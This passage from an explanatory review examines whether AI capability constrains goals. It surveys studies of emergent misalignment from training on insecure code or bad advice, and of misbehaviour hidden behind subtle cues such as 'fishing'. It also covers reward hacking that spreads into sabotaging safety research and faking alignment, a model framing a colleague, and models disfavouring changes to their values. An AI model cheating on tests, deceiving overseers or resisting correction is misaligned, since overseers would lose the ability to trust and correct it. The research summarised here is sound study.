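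The educational control suggests that the models learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code. An assistant that secretly gives a trusting user dangerous code is probably malicious, while one that writes it for a class is not. So the goals or habits that training produces depend on the data, but a developer who assumed that a model learns only the task it is trained on would not predict them.

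It is unclear how common the effect is. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four models it tested, including GPT-4.1 and two large models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. But when they trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, only two, both very large, became more misaligned from the insecure code in each of two training runs.

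Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment scores for the same answers change substantially with the judge or threshold used. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a Qwen model on risky and safe financial advice. Just 40 examples of safe advice seemed to correct the misalignment, which did not return even when they trained the model on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. Their result casts more doubt on claims that a few good examples will repair a model than on the original finding, which they reproduced.

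Betley and colleagues' results leave open the possibility that a model could write insecure code and otherwise behave well. Their educational control seemed to do this, but Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained on the same educational data, gives misaligned answers when a question contains cues from the training prompts. Betley and colleagues' study is evidence of what training tends to produce by default, but little evidence of what it could produce if developers aimed for the narrow behaviour.

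### Forcing the narrow solution

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Neel Nanda and colleagues set out to train a model that gave bad medical advice but was otherwise normal. Training on bad medical advice alone produced broad misalignment, as training on insecure code had. Adding good advice on other subjects to the data did not reliably confine the misalignment to medicine.

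What worked was a penalty on changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. As the model learned from the bad medical advice, the researchers also gave it text about other subjects and compared its predictions with those of the original model. They measured the difference with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc used to compare an agent's old and new pictures of the world. In outline, training then minimized

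total loss = error on the bad medical advice + λ × change in behaviour on other subjects

where λ sets how strict the penalty is. With a suitable penalty, the model gave bad medical advice and remained well behaved on other subjects. The combination is therefore reachable by a method that people can carry out, and have carried out.

The researchers then compared the narrow solution with the general one to find out why ordinary training arrives at the general one. They called the general solution more efficient because it fitted the bad medical advice better than the narrow one did for a given size of change to the network. They also called it more stable because it still fitted the data fairly well after they disturbed what the model had learned, while the narrow solution's fit worsened faster.

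A plausible explanation is that the narrow model has to learn both to give harmful advice and to do so only about medicine, while the general model has to learn only the first. The original model also seems to have already had the idea of being harmful in general. When the researchers applied each learned change to the model as it processed ordinary text like that used in pretraining, the general change affected its predictions more. Human writing contains many characters who are harmful in general, but few who are careful and honest about everything except medicine.

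Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis concerns a different kind of efficiency, that of the finished agent. Once trained, a narrowly harmful model could be just as capable as a generally harmful one. The extra work falls to the developer, who has to know which behaviour to protect and gather text that protects it.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach the narrow solution without a penalty. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice while varying how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) rose and fell during training. They looked for pairs of runs in which the model that had learned the financial advice better also behaved better on other subjects, but found no meaningful difference of this kind. In most cases, the better a model had learned the harmful data, the worse it behaved elsewhere. This fits the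 finding that the general solution is easier to reach, although changing the learning rate is a rather weak way to search for alternatives.

Schreiber and Goldstein had more success by stopping early. They saved each model repeatedly during its training on insecure code and looked for the last version that behaved no worse than a model trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs on open models that ended in misalignment, that version had already learned at least 90% of the task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. They could not save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but training it at 3% of the usual learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98% of its performance on the task.

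Misalignment was harder to prevent when models learned to give bad medical advice. All 12 models that learned this became misaligned, on average after only 39% of the task, and early stopping never prevented it without giving up more than a tenth of the task. The penalty used by Soligo and colleagues did produce models that gave bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned. But part of the difference comes from how Schreiber and Goldstein measured misalignment. They relied partly on questions about harm and people's safety, which are close to what the models were learning to get wrong. When they tested for general untruthfulness instead, early stopping again worked in about two-thirds of the affected cases.

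A model can also appear to have learned only the narrow behaviour when it has learned the broad one but shows it only in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. It also gave none when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but when the user was bored on a *fishing* trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Mixing in harmless recipes had limited the contexts in which the model misbehaved, but in those contexts the misbehaviour still extended far beyond recipes.

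The same happened with code. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. Training on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation after the insecure code did not remove the problem.

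These results also weaken one of Belrose and Pope's reasons for thinking scheming unlikely. They argued that networks favour functions whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. The models in these experiments learned to switch between good and bad behaviour on cues as slight as the word "fishing" or a request about formatting, though they were not schemers.

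None of the follow-ups gives an example of a combination that training cannot reach. They show that it is harder to train a model to have only the harmful habit than to have both the habit and a bad character. How much harder depends on the habit and the method. A developer who relies on standard tests may wrongly conclude that a model has only the habit.

### When cheating on tests spreads

In all of these experiments, researchers trained the model to imitate harmful answers. A model can also discover bad behaviour on its own if that behaviour earns reward. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that developers did not intend. In a coding task, for example, the model might write a program that exits with a success signal before any tests run.

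In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat like this. They told a model about some hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents, which are invented texts that resemble ordinary web pages and articles. Then they used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks where the hacks worked, taken from Anthropic's production training. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users, sabotage AI safety research and pretend to be better aligned than it was, though it had not been rewarded for any of these things.

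The researchers then used a prompt that told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment at the end of training was 75% to 90% lower. Like the educational control in the study of insecure code, the new prompt changed what the behaviour implied about the assistant without changing the behaviour. A good assistant could cheat with permission, so cheating no longer implied that the assistant was dishonest.

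Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced both parts of the result. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model had to cheat to pass. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to. With an inoculation prompt, models that cheated scored about as well on alignment as models that had never cheated.

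Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, got less consistent results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used four open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. When the prompt described the hacks, all four learned to cheat under most settings, but the most misaligned of these models misbehaved only 6.4% of the time, averaged over six tests. Models that had learned about the hacks from synthetic documents sometimes misbehaved more. One small Olmo model averaged 12.8%, mostly because of a test in which an AI trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. The model did so 65% of the time. In another set of runs, the largest GPT-OSS model became significantly less misaligned after learning to cheat.

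Inoculation also helped less clearly in their experiments, and the highest rates on two of the tests came from models trained with inoculation prompts. They trained only one model with each prompt, so this is weak evidence against the technique. The uneven results are stronger evidence that cheating and general misbehaviour are not linked in every model.

Training can therefore produce a model that cheats on tests but otherwise behaves well, and in Anthropic's experiments, adding one line to the prompt came close to doing so. But the cheating and the good behavior may again be less separate than they appear. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small Qwen models that cheated nearly all the time when their training prompt contained an inoculation line and almost never after the researchers removed it, so the cheating depended on the line. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling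 an inoculation prompt, even ones with the opposite meaning, could bring out broad misalignment in models that otherwise seemed fine. The effect was smaller but still present when models learned from their own outputs, as they do in reinforcement learning.

Developers would prefer not to depend on the prompt. Jose and Stastny tried to give the model the same idea in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. The model seemed convinced, since it spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own hacks. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents.

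The documents did have an effect when Jose and Stastny used them to link reward hacking with particular ethical opinions previously unconnected to it. Models that learned to cheat then adopted those opinions. The researchers suggest that documents can create a new association but struggle to override an old one, such as the association between cheating and bad character. At the scale they tested, a sentence in the training prompt could produce a model that cheated but otherwise behaved well, while training beforehand on 200 million words or word fragments of argument could not.

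## How goals and safety vary with capability in current models

In the experiments on bad medical advice and cheating, researchers changed one model at a time and looked for side effects. Researchers can also look for constraints by comparing finished models to see whether the more capable ones share goals or traits that the less capable ones lack. If every highly capable model had the same goals, that would be some evidence that current training cannot easily produce capable models with other goals.

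### Preferences in forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences that language models express. They collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because some models favour one letter whatever it stands for.

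They then looked for a set of utilities that would account for each model's choices. They treated the utility of an outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so the probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the same function as in Christiano's race model. If x has a mean of 2, y has a mean of 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. When the fitted utilities also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, a single ranking explains most of what the model chooses.

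Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. Circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, whereas random answers would produce them in 25%. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

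More capable models also had more similar utilities, even across developers. This resembles the convergence that Land and others predict, but the models did not converge on valuing power. More capable models gave lower utilities to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, and how much they valued other kinds of power showed no trend with capability.

To measure how willing models are to have their values changed, the researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. They then checked whether the model gave lower utilities to reversals of its stronger preferences, much as Gandhi would object more to a pill that made him want to murder than to one that changed his taste in tea. Larger models showed this pattern more.

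Noise may explain part of this trend. A model that answered at random would show no link between how strongly it held a preference and how much it disliked losing it, so it would count as more willing to change than a model with clear preferences. Less capable models answer less consistently, so they would look more tolerant of change even if they were not. Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values. The shutdown tests are better evidence about resistance because they recorded what models did when someone asked them to stop.

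### Does the question create the preference?

*Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o seemed to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether this result came from forcing the model to choose. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries.

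The original method partly accounts for indifference. Mazeika and colleagues found that models with no clear preference often answer "A" every time, or "B" every time. Averaging over both orders of the options turns this pattern into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict choices better. But an average doesn't show whether a model that leans slightly towards one country would act on that leaning if it didn't have to choose. A neutral answer doesn't prove that a model is impartial either, since developers may have trained it to avoid stating such preferences.

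Other models besides GPT-4o have this problem. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended on the situation. When asked directly about their preferences, they gave such answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. So forced choices can make models look more decisive than they are. This is a serious objection to the exchange rates between lives, but a weaker one to the trend in coherence, because it doesn't explain why more capable models' forced answers form a more consistent ranking.

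Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, challenged the trend itself. If a model prefers a ceasefire to a new museum, it should also prefer a lasting peace to the museum. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They compared all seven versions, including the original, with 30 unrelated outcomes, asking models each question 20 times. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

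| Model | Comparisons passed without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Coherence did not rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B passed 60.0% of comparisons when it answered without reasoning. Letting a model reason before it answered usually improved coherence more than making it larger, although it made GLM-4.5 less coherent.

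A single small dip across the seven versions counts as failing the test, but a model passes if it chooses all seven equally often. The curves for Opus 4.6 were notably flat, so its high score may partly reflect insensitivity to the differences between versions. Opus 4.6 also wrote the versions, which gave it an advantage. The effect of model size is hard to study here too, because developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, a practice called distillation. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation may make the smaller models more coherent.

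A consistent ranking would matter most if models worked towards the outcomes they ranked highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models and found that these predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

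Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since work done after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. They also did worse work than usual when success would fund something generally harmful. Some values therefore affect what models produce, but an outcome's position in a fitted ranking is poor evidence that it is a final goal. The models may also have given little weight to a promise from an imaginary sponsor.

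### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) examines whether models' mistakes, rather than their preferences, are consistent. A capable AI that pursued the wrong goal should repeatedly fail in the same direction. One that failed differently each time would resemble an accident-prone factory more than a paperclip maximizer.

The paper separates the two with a standard formula:

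error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a system's average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely its results scatter around that average. Suppose four machines are meant to cut wire into 10-centimetre lengths. If a machine produces two different lengths, it produces each half the time.

| Machine | Lengths it cuts | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
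|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 14 cm | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| B | 6 or 14 cm | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| C | 12 or 16 cm | 14 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| D | 9 or 13 cm | 11 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

Machine A behaves as if it had a different target, while machine B is right on average but erratic. Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. It is a share of the error, so it can rise while a system improves. Turning machine C into machine D, for example, would cut its error by three-quarters but raise its error-incoherence from 20% to 80%.

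The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all well behind the best models of late 2026. They gave the models questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, as well as software bugs to fix, generally repeating each at least 30 times. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

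The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Hard questions tend to take longer reasoning, but the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. In one example, when asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models' mistakes were less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

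The paper concludes that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently and not in pursuit of a stable goal. This would be mildly reassuring about the paperclip scientist, but the evidence is indirect. Someone who badly wants to win at chess can still lose in a different way each time, so inconsistent failures do not rule out a stable goal. A schemer that answered every test question correctly would make no errors to analyse. The method also works only on tasks with a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues warn that consistent errors could become the main kind where developers reward the wrong thing.

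Variance may also be easier to remove than bias. When the researchers averaged several attempts by o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world usually can't average several attempts, because it can't undo the first, but it might check its plans before acting.

These results are compatible with those of *Utility Engineering*, because a model could rank outcomes consistently and still fail unpredictably at long tasks. They are also compatible with the finding that reasoning often makes preferences more coherent. Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on and off, whereas error-incoherence rose when a model happened to reason for longer than usual. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

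### Does safety training make models less capable?

Developers most want models that are both highly capable and safe, but safety training could make a model worse at other things. This loss is called a safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a training method meant to avoid the tax, defines it for reasoning models as the fall in reasoning performance caused by safety training. For example, if a model solves 60% of a set of problems before safety training and 54% after it, the tax is 6 percentage points.

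*Safety Tax* (2025) found that training a model to reason improved its reasoning but made it less safe. Safety training afterwards made the model safe again, at the expense of some of its reasoning ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind with two sets of safety data, in which the set that improved safety more also reduced general capability more.

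A model could reason worse after safety training because safety and reasoning ability are hard to combine. A more ordinary explanation is that training a network on one kind of example can overwrite what it learned from another. To test this, researchers could train a copy of the model for just as long on something unrelated to safety, such as recipes. If the copy's reasoning declined by the same amount, the loss would come from retraining in general and not from safety training in particular.

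Later work supports the ordinary explanation, because the size of the loss depends on the method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several ways to reduce it. One method freezes the parts of the network that matter most for reasoning and trains the rest to behave safely. Another study found that safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning balanced safety and reasoning better. The 2025 survey reports that combining the parameters of different models worked better than several alternatives.

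The survey says that a slight loss remains even with such methods. It also defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which assumes that the loss is unavoidable when that is the question here. The definition in *SAVeR²* is more useful because it allows the tax to be zero. Even if every known method caused a small loss, that would be only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's strong form, which covers all designs.

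Developers can also intervene before a model learns anything dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering the data used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The aim is to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A user who retrains such a model may be able to stop it from refusing harmful requests, but can't uncover knowledge it never acquired.

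Developers filter training data to make a model less capable in one field, so they have to measure the unwanted losses on tasks outside that field. Discarding every document about viruses would leave a model ignorant of much of medicine, but a narrower filter might leave enough information for the model to work out the missing facts. If no filter could avoid both problems, a model could not be highly skilled in biology and also ignorant of biological weapons. That constraint would be between two capabilities rather than between a capability and a goal, since a model that knew nothing about weapons could still have the goal of hurting people.

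### Ten alignment failures and a loose check on capability

Anthropic researchers tested safety training on a wider range of behaviour in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to invent training methods against ten failures, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs to please them, power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time and shared their results.

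The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. If a model behaved well in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half the gap. They combined the scores from several tests so that a method had to improve every score to earn anything.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved behaviour on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods that the researchers chose to test further worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is some evidence that the same fixes can work at different levels of capability, although the larger models were still far less capable than the best models. Separate teams of agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

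The study did not hold capability constant. It rejected a method only if the trained model did clearly worse on MMLU, a set of school mathematics problems or a test of following instructions, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the original model's interval. On a 500-question test, for example, an original model that got 60% right would have an interval of about 56% to 64%. A trained model that got 52% right would have one of about 48% to 56%. The two intervals just overlap, so the method would pass despite a fall of 8 points.

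Chen and colleagues say that the best methods "largely" preserve capability, but acknowledge that these methods may harm abilities the study did not measure. They also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That matters because *Safety Tax* found that training for reasoning could undo safety.

The team also collected 30 ideas for the same problem from 28 people with experience in AI safety. Some of these ideas made the models safer but failed the capability check, while the best automated methods passed it and closed more of the gap. The comparison was uneven, because the agents could revise their methods many times and the people could not. Still, it shows that when one method reduces a model's capability, another may not.

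In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples raised the model's alignment score to 65%, while the released version scored 72%. The researchers rejected any data that made one of the ten failures significantly worse, because fixing one failure can worsen another. Good traits can therefore conflict with each other as well as with capability, and testing for one failure at a time would not reveal this.

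### Why a pattern across models does not show a limit

Even if all these measurements had agreed, and every capable model had the same coherent preferences, including a preference against having them changed, that would not show that a capable model with other preferences is impossible. The models compared are too few and too closely related.

*Utility Engineering* used 33 models in most of its experiments. They come from only seven developers, and 23 of them belong to Meta's Llama family or Alibaba's Qwen family. Models in a family share much of their design and training data, and different developers also collect text from many of the same sources. If ten models express the same opinion because they learned it from the same web pages, they are closer to one observation than to ten. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping data explains why models' utilities converge.

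Distillation makes models even less independent, since a model trained on another's outputs can inherit its preferences. Hägele and colleagues also cite evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable. This could be because all capable minds tend to think alike, or equally because developers have copied one another's methods.

A company that spends more on making its models capable may also spend more on training them to be safe. More capable models' dislike of coercive power might therefore come from their safety training rather than from their capability. To find out, researchers would have to vary one factor while holding the other constant, for example by giving models of different sizes the same safety training, or by giving copies of one model different safety training.

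Mazeika and colleagues did something like the second experiment when they retrained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of open questions on which it named its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%, so it still used its ranking almost as much as before. The model could therefore have different preferences at the same level of capability. But it is a small model, so the result is only weak evidence about how easily developers could change the preferences of a much more capable one.

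A single counterexample would show that a combination of goals and capabilities is possible, but the combination could be possible however many models lack it. Repeated failures to build an exception would be better evidence of a limit than a correlation across existing models, especially if independent groups used different data and training methods and had good reason to expect success. Even then, the failures would mainly be evidence about what the methods tried so far can produce.
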